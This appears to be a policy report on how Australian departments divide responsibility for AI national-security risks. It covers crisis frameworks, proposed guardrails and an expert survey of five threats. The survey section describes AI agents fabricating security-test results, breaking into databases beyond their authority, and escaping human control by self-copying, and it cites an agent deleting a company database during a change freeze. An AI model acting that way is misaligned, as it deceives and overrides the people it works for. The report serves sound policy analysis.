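# Gaps in Australia's governance of AI risks to national security

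## How the Australian Government divides responsibility for AI and national security

Many Australian federal departments and agencies share responsibility for the risks that artificial intelligence (AI) poses to national security. Most were given their duties for other reasons, such as catching criminals, protecting power stations or promoting industry, and AI affects all of that work. A general-purpose model, which people can use for many tasks, may help a criminal break into a hospital's computers or a terrorist make a biological weapon. Hostile states can use the same models for espionage or sabotage. An AI agent, which is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction, may act against the intentions of its developer or user in ways they cannot readily stop, which specialists call loss of control. The government can also harm itself, for instance by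 giving an unreliable system access to sensitive records.

Australian law does not give any single agency responsibility for responding when a general-purpose AI model helps someone attack Australia or does damage on its own. Responsibility depends on the kind of damage and the task involved, since the agency that should anticipate an attack is usually not the one that can order anyone to stop it.

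The government has defended this division of duties as deliberate. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the National AI Plan of December 2025, leaves each agency and regulator responsible for AI harms within its own field. The government reasons that Australia already has strong laws, most of them technology-neutral (they govern conduct or harm regardless of the tool used), and that the regulators who apply those laws know their sectors best. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made a similar point in a speech previewed in Capital Brief's *Anthony Albanese to create new Office of AI under his department's control*. He argued that AI touches every minister's work, so it was natural that the response had been "issue-by-issue, sector-by-sector". He also called for more coordination, as governments had provided for civil aviation in the 1920s and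 genetics in the 1990s.

The sector approach has considerable merit, because fraud is still fraud when a chatbot writes the email, and a bank regulator understands banks. It works less well when a problem originates in a model that belongs to no sector and affects several sectors at once.

### How a duty reaches a minister

The basic document is the Administrative Arrangements Order, which the Governor-General makes on the government's advice. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's short explanation, *Administrative Arrangements Order* (2025), describes the order as the formal allocation of executive responsibility among ministers. The departments and agencies that answer to one senior minister make up a portfolio. The Federal Register of Legislation lists one order in force, dated 13 May 2025 and amended in mid-2025.

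The Australian Government's *Administrative Arrangements Order* (2025) lists the "matters", or subjects, that each department deals with and the Acts of Parliament that its minister administers. A department also deals with anything that arises under its minister's Acts. If an Act is not listed for any minister, the minister whose department deals with its subject administers it.

The order does not list AI as a separate matter for any of the departments that lead in this field. The closest wording is in the entry for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which covers technology policy, including "safe and responsible use". The Department of Home Affairs is responsible for national security policy and operations, cyber security policy, cybercrime and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade is responsible for arms control and international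 cyber affairs. Someone therefore has to classify an AI problem before using the order to identify the responsible department, and many AI problems fit more than one heading. For example, a model that is very good at finding software flaws is a matter for technology policy, cyber security policy and talks with other governments. The rule for unlisted Acts has the same weakness, because if Parliament passed a law on dangerous AI models, the industry minister and the home affairs minister could each reasonably claim responsibility for it.

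Responsibility for some subjects is already divided among ministers. Four ministers share the Intelligence Services Act 2001, with Defence responsible for the part covering the Australian Signals Directorate and Home Affairs for the part covering the domestic security service. Responsibility for the laws on weapons of mass destruction is similarly divided. The Attorney-General administers the Crimes (Biological Weapons) Act 1976, the foreign minister the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994, and the defence minister the Weapons of Mass Destruction (Prevention of Proliferation) Act 1995. Health is responsible for gene technology.

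A matter makes a department responsible for advising and preparing policy, but only an Act can give it power over anybody outside the government. The industry department has a wide matter, technology policy, but no Act on its list regulates AI models. Home Affairs has wide matters and strong Acts, including the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (the SOCI Act), but that Act puts its duties on the owners and operators of listed assets such as power grids and hospitals. The National AI Plan also calls Home Affairs the "national security policy lead on AI", a title that does not appear in the order. A policy lead coordinates advice, and the title gives Home Affairs no legal power.

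Powers under an Act usually belong to a particular minister, who cannot hand them to a colleague by informal agreement. Tony Burke, who was minister for both Home Affairs and Cyber Security, needed a signed instrument to let the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, act in his place for one week in April 2026. The Australian Government's *Acts Interpretation (Ministerial Acting Arrangements for the Home Affairs Portfolio) Authorisation* (2026) set a start date and an end time to the hour. Prime ministers can also change how responsibilities are divided across all portfolios. The order of May 2025 moved law enforcement policy and operations from the Attorney-General's portfolio to Home Affairs, so one minister now oversees the police while another is responsible for most of the criminal law they enforce.

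### The main bodies and the limits of their powers

The table lists the eleven most important bodies and their portfolios under the order in force. The last column shows the limits of each body's authority.

| Body | Portfolio | Task that bears on AI | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Industry, Science and Resources | Technology policy; houses the AI Safety Institute, which tests and analyses models | Order a developer to test, change or withdraw a model: it has no Act for the purpose |
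| Department of Home Affairs | Home Affairs | Policy on national security, cyber security and critical infrastructure; administers the SOCI Act and the Cyber Security Act 2024 | Use the SOCI Act against an AI developer that owns or operates no listed asset |
| Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) | Home Affairs | Intelligence on espionage, foreign interference, sabotage and terrorism | Regulate companies or prosecute anybody |
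| Australian Federal Police | Home Affairs | Investigation of federal crimes, including cybercrime | Charge an AI system: it needs a person or company that may have committed an offence |
| Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Defence | Foreign electronic intelligence, cyber security advice and technical help, cyber operations | Make a private firm follow its advice |
| Office of National Intelligence | Prime Minister and Cabinet | Assessments for the government; coordination of the intelligence agencies | Regulate companies or run a police or military response |
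| Department of Defence | Defence | Military operations and research; export controls on military and dual-use technology | Call out troops within Australia on its own authority |
| Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade | Foreign Affairs and Trade | Treaties, arms control, sanctions, cyber diplomacy | Bind a foreign government or developer through diplomacy alone |
| Attorney-General's Department | Attorney-General's | Criminal law policy, privacy, human rights | Investigate crimes |
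| Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Prime Minister and Cabinet | Coordination of national security policy; upkeep of the crisis framework; home of the Office of AI since July 2026 | Exercise powers that an Act gives to other ministers |
| National Emergency Management Agency | Home Affairs | Coordination of federal help in emergencies; guidance on crisis plans | Take over state emergency services or other ministers' powers |

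Some of these limits are deliberate. Few Australians would want an intelligence service that could also prosecute, and the rules on calling out troops exist to keep the army out of ordinary policing. But all eleven bodies share one limit that has no such rationale. None of them administers an Act designed to make AI developers test a model before release or withdraw it afterwards.

Separate bodies oversee the government's own use of AI. The Department of Finance leads the uptake of AI in the public service and has $28.9 million over four years to do so, according to its *APS AI Plan* (2026), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing. Home Affairs oversees the Protective Security Policy Framework, the security rules that federal departments must follow when they authorise AI systems. The framework has some force inside government. Its advisory on the most capable models, *Cyber Security Readiness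 in the Frontier AI Era*, sets out what government entities "must" do about old systems and known weaknesses that such models make easier to exploit.

### Five tasks, and what counts as a gap

Managing AI risks, like any serious risk, involves at least five separate jobs: assessing the risk, setting policy on it, compelling people to act when persuasion fails, responding when it becomes a crisis, and reviewing afterwards how everyone performed.

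Estimating how likely a given group is to use a given AI model for an attack requires knowledge of both the group and the model. ASIO and the Office of National Intelligence study the identities and intentions of people and states, while the AI Safety Institute studies what models can do. The people with these two kinds of knowledge work in different portfolios.

More departments share responsibility for policy than for any of the other four functions. The Department of Industry handles policy on technology in general, and Home Affairs handles policy on security. Industry also leads a strategy for international engagement on AI jointly with the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. None of this work requires legal power, which may be why so many departments can do it at once.

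In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published guidance on AI agents, which recommends that organisations set points at which a human must approve higher-risk actions, keep logs, and have a way to halt an agent mid-task. The advice looks sound, but the directorate only "urges" organisations to adopt it, and a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. Home Affairs may be able to use the SOCI Act to require something similar of a company that runs a power grid, but there is no equivalent for companies that build the agents.

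The fourth task, response, has its own framework, which the next part of this section describes. Review is stronger than one might expect, at least for public bodies. The Australian National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament, examined how two agencies manage cyber security incidents. AUSTRAC, the financial intelligence agency, accepted nine recommendations, and Services Australia, which pays welfare and Medicare benefits, accepted ten. Another performance audit, *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework*, covered the government's processes for learning from crises. Other reviews are less independent. After criminals attacked MediSecure, an electronic prescriptions company, in 2024, the National Office of Cyber Security evaluated how well governments had coordinated their response (Department of Home Affairs, *MediSecure Evaluation Report*). That office is part of the portfolio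 that coordinated the response. Such a review may contain useful detail because its writers know what happened, but it is a weaker check than an outside audit.

A governance gap is a task that is needed to manage a risk but that no body has both the duty and the power to carry out. In some cases, no body has the duty. In others, a body has the duty but not the power. For example, a department might be required to advise on dangerous models but be unable to make developers hand over information about them. An overlap occurs when two or more bodies have the same task for the same risk and no rule settles which of them decides.

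Two agencies can work on the same threat without creating an overlap in this sense. ASIO and ASD may both follow one foreign hacking group by different methods, and the government is probably better informed as a result. An overlap becomes a gap in practice when a decision is due and each body can reasonably assume that the other will make it. Very broad remits make this more likely. In October 2025, Department of Home Affairs officials told colleagues in the industry department that almost any AI harm could involve the Home Affairs portfolio, depending on its severity and the facts. They offered this only as an indication, and it is a reasonable description of a department that deals with threats of all kinds. But it leaves open how severe a harm has to be before Home Affairs takes over from the body previously responsible.

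Suppose a criminal gang abroad uses an American company's AI model to break into a large Australian hospital. ASD can help the hospital's technicians. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, an official in the Home Affairs portfolio, can bring the agencies and the hospital together, and Home Affairs can invoke the hospital's duties under the SOCI Act if the hospital is a listed asset. The police can investigate, because hacking is a crime whatever software the hacker used. Technology-neutral law therefore covers most of the tasks, as the government says it does. Someone also needs to get the company to cut off the gang's account, find out whether other customers are doing the same thing, and fix whatever made the attack easy. The company may well do all this when asked, but if it refuses or is slow, no Australian body has a law designed to compel it.

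If an AI agent had instead broken into the hospital while pursuing a harmless goal that a customer had set, the damage and most of the response would be the same. But the police would no longer have an obvious suspect, because serious hacking offences generally depend on what a person intended or knew.

A gap in this sense concerns duties and powers. It does not mean that harm will occur or that a new law is the best remedy. Leaving a gap can be sensible if a government has actually decided that the risk is too remote to justify giving anyone the power to deal with it.

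### How the crisis framework chooses a leader

The *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* (2024), a Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet policy rather than an Act, covers the government's response to crises. It defines a crisis as an event that needs an immediate federal response outside normal government business, and expressly includes "technology-caused" events. The states and territories respond first within their own borders. The federal government supports them, steps in when a crisis exceeds their capacity, or handles matters outside their responsibility.

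The framework lists identified hazards and assigns each a lead minister, a coordinating agency and a lead senior official. Each hazard also has a national plan with more specific arrangements, under which agencies may keep operational plans and standard procedures. When a crisis begins, officials can look up who is in charge without first having to settle it. The leaders coordinate but gain no new legal authority, and every other minister keeps their statutory powers.

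The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework (AGCMF)* has had an annex on cyber incidents since September 2023. The online edition defines cyber incidents as unwanted or unexpected events that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or the information in it. This definition applies regardless of who or what caused the event, so the cyber arrangements apply when an AI agent enters a government database without permission, just as they would for a human hacker.

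AI is harder to place because the list sorts crises by what happens, whereas AI is a cause. The same model could contribute to a computer intrusion, a disease outbreak and a power failure, which are the responsibility of different ministers. For a hazard that is not on the list, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet works with the National Emergency Management Agency and others to find a coordinating agency, based on where the impacts mainly fall. It does the same when several events happen at once and their consequences converge. An unfamiliar AI crisis would therefore eventually have a coordinating agency, but officials would be choosing it while the crisis was under way.

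The arrangement is defensible. Doctors treating the victims of an engineered virus need the health system's support, and for the first few days it may matter little to them whether an AI model helped design the virus. Making AI a separate hazard could even do harm by replacing a gap with an overlap, since a cyber attack by an AI agent would then fall under two hazards with two lead ministers.

Still, this defence does not address another weakness in the rule about impacts. The rule sends the problem to the agency that knows about the damage, but someone also has to deal with the cause by contacting the developer, working out whether the model is still doing harm elsewhere, and having it restricted or shut down. An agency chosen because people are ill or the power is out has no particular skill at that. The rule is also of little use before there are impacts. If a developer reported that an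 AI agent had copied itself to computers outside the developer's control but had so far done nothing, officials would have no damage to guide their choice of agency. The framework does not make anyone responsible for preventing such damage either, because it leaves out prevention and long-term risk reduction and starts with preparation for an imminent crisis.

The government has acknowledged at least part of the difficulty. The September 2025 revision of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework (AGCMF)* (2025), version 4.1, made only minor administrative updates, according to its version history. Three months later, in the National AI Plan, the government promised to consider how the framework should handle AI-related harms, so that roles and responsibilities would stay clear. In 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI at Services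 Australia, the department published its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, which includes a section on what AI means for crisis response more broadly, but its appendix on who leads in a crisis is still arranged by hazard.

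## 2023 to mid-2025: general AI rules that left out defence and intelligence

The crisis framework leaves prevention to other parts of government, and between 2023 and 2025 the industry department did most of the public work on preventing harm from AI. The department treated AI mainly as a matter for businesses and their customers. It had published eight voluntary ethics principles in 2019, and by 2023 it was worried that Australians were slow to adopt AI, partly because they did not trust it. Making AI safer would also make more people willing to use it.

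Ed Husic, then industry and science minister, opened a public consultation in June 2023. In *Safe and responsible AI*, he presented it as a search for gaps in Australia's rules and ways to fill them. The Australian Government (2023) excluded AI's implications for national security, jobs and intellectual property from its discussion paper, along with purely military uses. It included AI with both military and civilian uses, which it said would need continued work across government.

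The consultation excluded more than secrecy required. Few people outside government could have said much about classified systems, but they could have discussed whether a chatbot on public sale can help somebody make a weapon.

The Australian Government received 510 submissions to its consultation on safe and responsible AI. In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, published in January 2024, it said it would consider mandatory guardrails, meaning enforceable safety duties, and would work with industry on a voluntary standard in the meantime. According to *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of a November 2024 Senate committee report, the government also accepted that existing laws did not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harm before it occurred, and that the rules did not deal well enough with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose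 models of the day. Both conclusions are in tension with its later reliance on existing law.

### The declarations at Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023 the government also addressed much worse risks than biased hiring software, when Australia and 27 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. The signatories agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian advocacy group, told an Australian Senate committee that signing had committed Australia to developing policies that included ways to evaluate models, supporting an international network of safety research, and cooperating more closely with other countries on frontier risks.

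In May 2024 Australia also joined the Seoul Declaration, in which ten countries and the European Union backed efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes. Neither declaration is legally binding or specifies which Australian agency should do the work. Australia did not announce its own institute until November 2025.

### The guardrails proposed in September 2024

The government's first detailed proposal for binding duties on AI developers was the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). The department reported an overwhelming view in earlier submissions that voluntary principles were no longer enough where the risks were high. It proposed ten guardrails for "developers", who build or adapt AI, and "deployers", who use it to provide a product or service. For high-risk AI, they would have to:

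1. publish who is accountable for the system and how the organisation will comply
2. identify risks and reduce them
3. secure the system and track the quality and origin of its data
4. test it before release and monitor it afterwards
5. make sure that people can understand it and step in
6. tell users when AI makes decisions about them, talks to them or generates content
7. give affected people a way to challenge the results
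8. share what they know about the system with other firms in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. assess the system against the guardrails and certify that it complies.

An AI system could count as high-risk because of its use. Organisations would weigh how severe and widespread the harm might be to people's rights, health, safety and legal position, to groups, and to the economy, society, environment and rule of law. Software that decides whether an applicant is suitable for a job would qualify, but software that fills in payroll details from timesheets probably would not.

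This method does not work for general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, borrowing from a Canadian bill, defined a general-purpose model as one that could serve a variety of purposes, whatever its makers intended. It proposed applying guardrails to all such models. It also asked whether a technical measure should identify the high-risk ones, such as a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations in training.

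Two of the duties in this part directly concern national security. Developers of general-purpose models would have had to test their own models for dangerous abilities by attacking them. Any organisation training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous abilities would have had to disclose the training run to the Australian Government. An Act like this would have created the power over developers that all eleven main bodies lack.

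It is less clear how well the guardrails would have worked on foreign companies. The department acknowledged that most highly capable models come from overseas, which was one reason it wanted the guardrails to match other countries' laws. Australia can set conditions on access to its own market much more easily than it can inspect an overseas laboratory. Open-weight models are even harder to regulate because anyone can download and alter them. The department asked for advice on what duties their developers and deployers should have.

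The guardrails could become law through changes to existing laws in each sector, a framework Act with common definitions for other laws to adopt, or a stand-alone AI Act with an independent regulator. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources liked the familiarity of the sector approach but expected it to produce "regulatory siloes" and leave harms unaddressed where they fell between regulated industries. A stand-alone Act would apply directly to developers, but it could duplicate existing duties and would need a new or existing body to act as regulator.

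The proposal discussed security risks more openly than the 2023 discussion paper had. The department wrote that AI helps foreign states tailor disinformation and lets less skilled people commit cyber crime. It listed weaponisation among the possible catastrophes and raised loss of control, though it thought the likelihood and severity were still unclear. Yet it proposed treating defence and national security *applications* separately from civilian ones, as the United States and the European Union had done.

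The proposal covered threats from other people's AI to some extent but left out the government's own most sensitive uses. The developer of a commercial model would still have had guardrails to meet if a hostile state misused the model, but an Australian intelligence agency's use of the same model would probably have fallen outside the scheme.

The American precedent, however, paired its exemption with separate measures for defence and national security. According to the department's own footnotes, the presidential order that set the civilian rules also called for a separate memorandum on AI in national security systems, and the US Department of Defense had a responsible-AI strategy. The Australian proposal exempted defence and national security without setting out separate rules for them.

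The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney objected, recommending in its submission that any law on high-risk AI avoid broad exemptions for defence and national security bodies and define risk on the basis of international human rights law (HTI, 2024). The word "broad" seems important, because some of the guardrails, such as telling people that a system has made a decision about them, suit an intelligence agency badly. Others, such as testing, record-keeping and human control, are suitable, and an agency could meet them without publishing anything.

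### What two parliamentary inquiries found

A Senate select committee on adopting AI reported in November 2024, while the department was still considering responses to its own proposal. The committee recommended the stand-alone Act, with high-risk uses defined by principles and a list of examples that expressly included general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

The Parliament of Australia's chapter mentions that frontier models might help design chemical weapons, find flaws in safety-critical software or evade human control, and the committee called preventing catastrophic uses a key consideration for regulation. But its stated reasons for singling out general-purpose models were mostly about the companies that make them. Amazon, Meta and Google had given evasive answers about their training data, and the senators were angry about market power and the use of copyrighted and personal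 material. These are good reasons for a law, but they are the concerns of a consumer regulator, and the three recommendations on regulation give no role to a security agency.

Two opposition senators, James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, put more stress on security, arguing in their *Dissenting report* that any AI policy should protect cyber security and national security without getting in the way of AI's benefits.

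The government did not respond until 1 April 2026. The Australian Government (2026) grouped the recommendations by theme and did not say which it accepted or rejected. Instead of proposing a new Act, it said that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and that the new AI Safety Institute would not be a regulator. The response has seven parts, on subjects including data centres, copyright and elections. National security is one item in a long list under safety and regulation, where the government repeats that Home Affairs is the policy lead. The industry department consulted 21 other bodies on the response, including Defence, Home Affairs, the Australian Federal Police and ASD. The list does not include ASIO or the Office of National Intelligence.

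Meanwhile, another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, had looked at how the government itself used AI. *Policy and regulatory environment*, a chapter of its early 2025 report, records evidence that the industry department and the Digital Transformation Agency were leading the government's AI policy. The industry minister was responsible for the whole-of-economy approach, while the agency, which was in the Finance portfolio, described its role as covering digital technology within government.

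Neither is a security agency. Home Affairs warned the Senate inquiry in 2024 that hostile actors would use stolen data to improve their own AI models, but this did not give it a leading role in AI policy.

The audit committee also heard that the two leaders had little power over other agencies. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, an academic research centre, said the Digital Transformation Agency could only advise agencies, while the Commonwealth Ombudsman could investigate them but not direct them. The audit office worried about agencies assessing themselves, because they had already shown signs of "optimism bias" when they assessed their own compliance with cyber security rules. Forty public bodies answered the committee's questions about emerging technologies. Most had briefed their audit and risk committees on AI, but none had commissioned an internal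 audit of its AI controls.

### How defence and intelligence govern their own AI

The rules that the audit committee found weak do not bind the defence and intelligence agencies. Federal departments and most agencies must follow the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), the second version of which took effect on 15 December 2025. When it announced the update, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) said the policy kept its exceptions for "the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community".

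The Digital Transformation Agency's (2025) implementation rules fully exempt seven of the ten organisations in the national intelligence community: ASIO, ASD, the Office of National Intelligence, the foreign intelligence service, the two defence intelligence bodies and the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission. For Home Affairs, the federal police and AUSTRAC, the rules exempt only their intelligence functions, so the policy still covers a Home Affairs office that processes visas. Exempt bodies "may voluntarily adopt elements" of the policy if they decide they can do so "without compromising national security capabilities or interests".

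According to InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*, the same exceptions in the first version, from September 2024, covered dozens of bodies, many of them likely to use AI in high-risk ways. That version required little of agencies, mainly that they appoint an accountable official and publish a statement on how they used AI. A public statement could give an adversary useful information, but an agency could appoint an official and keep the name secret, so it is hard to see why the exemption had to cover that requirement too.

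These agencies still have rules and supervision, even when one policy exempts them. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent official who can compel evidence, examines whether the main intelligence agencies act legally and properly, whether or not they use AI. ASD also has its own AI principles. Parliament of Australia records show that an audit office witness mentioned these principles at a hearing in November 2024, then asked whether an agency knows where all its AI tools are in use. That question is a reasonable test of any set of AI principles, but outsiders can't apply it to a secret agency.

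Defence has published more. In 2021 its scientists released *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a technical report that gave project teams a checklist and a risk matrix but was not official policy. The navy has a strategy to 2040 for robotics, autonomous systems and AI, and Defence set up an AI centre in 2024. International law also requires Australia to review whether any new weapon would be lawful.

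Critics think these arrangements have not kept up with military spending. *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), a June commentary in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, begins with the 2026 National Defence Strategy, which commits about A$425 billion to military capability by 2035–36. Much of that programme involves AI, including A$12 billion to A$15 billion for uncrewed systems.

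The argument is mainly about crises. New systems are designed to shorten the time between detecting something and responding to it, but in a standoff over Taiwan, alerts could come faster than diplomats can act. Officers under pressure tend to defer to a machine's recommendations, which is known as automation bias, until they do little more than confirm them. A rival may also misread what it detects. For example, a Chinese commander who detects Australia's Ghost Shark, an underwater drone, cannot easily tell whether it is there for conventional defence or to track submarines that carry nuclear weapons.

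To deal with these problems, The Strategist proposes three measures:

- points at which an AI-assisted decision must stop for human review before anyone acts on it
- decision-support systems whose high-stakes outputs an auditor can later reconstruct
- a public position on which decisions Australia will not hand to AI.

The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. The article shows that a great deal of money is going into systems that depend on AI, and it plausibly explains how they could go wrong, but it describes no case in which the Australian Defence Force lost control of a decision. The budget figures are for whole programmes, of which AI is only a part. The article also wrongly cites Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions as requiring human judgement in targeting. Article 36 concerns the review of new weapons, and the duties of people who plan attacks are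 elsewhere in the protocol.

Auditable records seem worth having whether or not the worst fears are right, because they would barely slow decisions in a crisis and would help investigators afterwards. Mandatory pauses are a harder choice, since they give up some of the time the new systems are meant to save. The article does not specify who should carry out the audits, which may be the hardest part to settle for classified systems.

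### The Productivity Commission's case for a pause

Consultation on the guardrails for everyone outside defence and intelligence closed in October 2024, but the government had not introduced a bill by the May 2025 election.

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing work on them. The commission had favoured light regulation before. It backed a risk-based approach in 2023, and the Australian Institute of Company Directors told the Senate committee that the commission had also advised against rules stricter than those of other countries.

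The new interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, took this further. The commission estimated that AI could add more than $116 billion to the economy over a decade, and it feared that poorly designed regulation would put some of that at risk. It wanted the government to assess how much each use of AI adds to the risks people already face. The government should change the law only if existing law, even with better guidance or enforcement, could not handle the extra risk. It should then amend that law or make new technology-neutral law, with AI-specific rules as a last resort. It should pause the steps towards mandatory guardrails until it had finished this gap analysis.

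There are good arguments for the commission's position. A government that legislates before it knows what its existing laws cover will probably duplicate some of them, and a small importer of technology gains little from rules that no other country has. Events abroad had also strengthened the commission's case. The industry department had relied on a Canadian bill and an American presidential order, but by early 2025 the bill had lapsed and a new president had revoked the order.

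Several objections were already on the record, some from the government itself. In its interim response of January 2024, the government had found that existing law did not prevent enough harm, and the department had predicted in its 2024 proposal that a sector-by-sector approach would make the gaps worse. The Parliament of Australia reports that industry officials told the audit committee that 84 per cent of respondents from industry and civil society preferred a framework Act or a stand-alone Act. People who answer consultations are not a fair sample of the public, but one would expect the businesses among them to resist regulation, and many evidently did not. Husic, who lost his ministry after the election, continued to argue for an economy-wide Act.

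Assessing AI uses one at a time works for a medical device or a lending decision, but it is poorly suited to the national security risks of general-purpose models. The most dangerous use of such a model may be one that no regulator has thought of, and if the harm is rare and catastrophic, there is little chance to amend the law after the first case.

The commission's final report, in December 2025, kept its preference for existing law. By then the government had taken much the same position in the National AI Plan. The commission did ask for missing reviews to begin immediately, which was sensible because the value of such a pause depends on the reviews that end it. The 2024–25 Budget had provided $4.2 million to clarify and strengthen existing laws that AI affects. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the priorities were health care, consumer law and copyright.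 Finishing those reviews would not have settled who should act when somebody uses a model to help make a weapon.

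## September 2025: experts rate five AI threats and find no agency in charge

The Productivity Commission wanted the government to work out which AI risks existing regulators could handle before it wrote any new law. Later in August 2025, Good Ancestors, the group that had told senators about Australia's commitments under the Bletchley Declaration, published its own answer in the *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test*, for which it asked 64 experts to rate five threats from general-purpose AI. For each threat, at least 78 per cent considered the government's measures inadequate.

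Members of the team presented the results to national security readers on 10 September in The Strategist article *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025). They wrote that existing regulators had most AI risks under control, but that nobody was responsible for understanding general-purpose AI and dealing with its risks.

Good Ancestors is a charity that campaigns on AI safety. Good Ancestors Policy (2023) told a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry that it was "dedicated to reducing existential risk", meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. In its *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026), the charity names Sadler, Grundy, Freeman and Sherburn as the report's authors and says that it helps organise a campaign group called Australians for AI Safety. Greg Sadler, the lead author and the charity's chief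 executive, coordinated the group's election campaign. Campaign supporters quoted in *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign* called for an Australian AI safety institute.

The people who ran the survey had a stake in the answer, because a finding that current measures are inadequate supports the reforms they wanted. This makes the choice of experts and the wording of the questions more important than usual, but it is no reason to discard the results.

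### A method borrowed from Britain

The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) is the public version of a classified assessment of the worst things that could happen to the country. Each risk has an owner, usually a department, which describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. The owner then estimates the chance of that scenario happening at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or two years for malicious acts. For a malicious act, officials weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of their targets.

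The owner also scores the damage in seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. According to the UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials combine these into one impact score and rate their confidence. Experts from industry, charities and universities then challenge the results.

Good Ancestors kept the British vocabulary for likelihood, the five-year period and a five-step scale of damage, but outside experts made the estimates instead of departments. They judged how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, how severe the harm could be, and whether the government's measures were adequate. In Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to Home Affairs ten days after the report came out, the charity defined the threats as follows:

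- Unreliable agent actions: an AI agent pursues the goal its user intended but does so incompetently. For example, it claims to have tested a system's security and has made up the results.
- Unauthorised agent actions: an agent competently pursues a goal its user did not intend, or exceeds its authority. Asked for market research, it breaks into a confidential database.
- Open-weight misuse: somebody strips the safety features from a model that anyone can download, and uses it to do harm.
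- Access to dangerous capabilities: a model gives people specialised knowledge that they would otherwise lack, such as how to make a biological, chemical or cyber weapon.
- Loss of control: an AI system escapes human control, for instance by copying itself or by improving itself in ways that people cannot follow.

Harm counted as "moderate" from about nine deaths, 18 casualties or A$20 million in economic cost. The higher levels were "significant" (from 41 deaths or $200 million), "severe" (from 201 deaths or $2 billion) and "catastrophic" (more than 1,000 deaths or $20 billion).

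Because of the "or", financial loss alone could meet the threshold. Twenty million dollars is a small sum for a national risk, and one bad software failure at a large company could cost that much without injuring anybody. The charity's own example of an unreliable agent is a failure of this kind, in which a coding agent deleted a company's database during a freeze on changes in July 2025.

### What the experts answered

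| Threat | Median likelihood of at least moderate harm within five years | Experts who put that likelihood at 55% or more | Experts who expected at least significant harm if it happened | Experts who expected catastrophic harm | Experts who rated government measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 55–75% | 71% | 48% | not stated | 78% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 40–50% | 47% | 43% | 9% | 80% |
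| Open-weight misuse | 55–75% | 52% | 67% | 17% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 40–50% | 33% | 77% | 42% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 10–20% | 18% | 74% | 54% | 93% |

The median for unauthorised actions is inferred from two documents. The report's press release, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), states that the group rated four threats as either "realistic probability" (40–50 per cent in the British vocabulary) or "likely" (55–75 per cent). The submission to Home Affairs identifies unreliable agents and open-weight misuse as the two with the higher median.

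The experts rated loss of control as the least likely threat but the worst if it happened, with a median severity of "catastrophic". They rated unreliable agents among the most likely threats and among the least severe. Their top priority for policy was access to dangerous capabilities, which they gave a middling likelihood and a median severity of "severe".

Converting a five-year chance to a yearly one makes it easier to compare with other risks. If the risk is the same every year and the five-year chance is *p*, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/5). For access to dangerous capabilities, a 40 per cent chance over five years is 9.7 per cent a year, and a 50 per cent chance is 12.9 per cent. For loss of control, 10 to 20 per cent over five years is about 2 to 4 per cent a year. The risk is probably not constant, though, because models were improving quickly, and experts answering in 2025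 may well have expected most of the danger towards 2030.

Figures like these are useful for ranking threats and deciding which to examine more closely. They also show that a fairly large group of informed people did not consider the threats remote, though a government would need to believe they were remote if it chose to leave a gap open. The figures are a poor basis for a budget or a forecast of deaths, and adding the five likelihoods together would double-count some cases because the threats overlap. For example, a criminal who downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it to write malicious software fits two of the definitions.

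Combining the likelihood and severity ratings can also mislead, because they may describe different scenarios. The experts gave a 40–50 per cent likelihood that dangerous capabilities would cause *at least* nine deaths or $20 million in harm. The article in The Strategist comes close to combining the ratings when it gives this likelihood and then says that, if the harm occurs, 201 to 1,000 people would die or the economy would lose $2 billion to $20 billion a year. A reader could easily conclude that the experts saw an even chance of hundreds of deaths. However, an expert who expected a $30 million fraud, and could also imagine an attack that killed 500 people, might reasonably have answered "realistic probability" to one question and "severe" to the other. The British method avoids this problem by rating the likelihood and impact of the same scenario.

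### How well the numbers stand up

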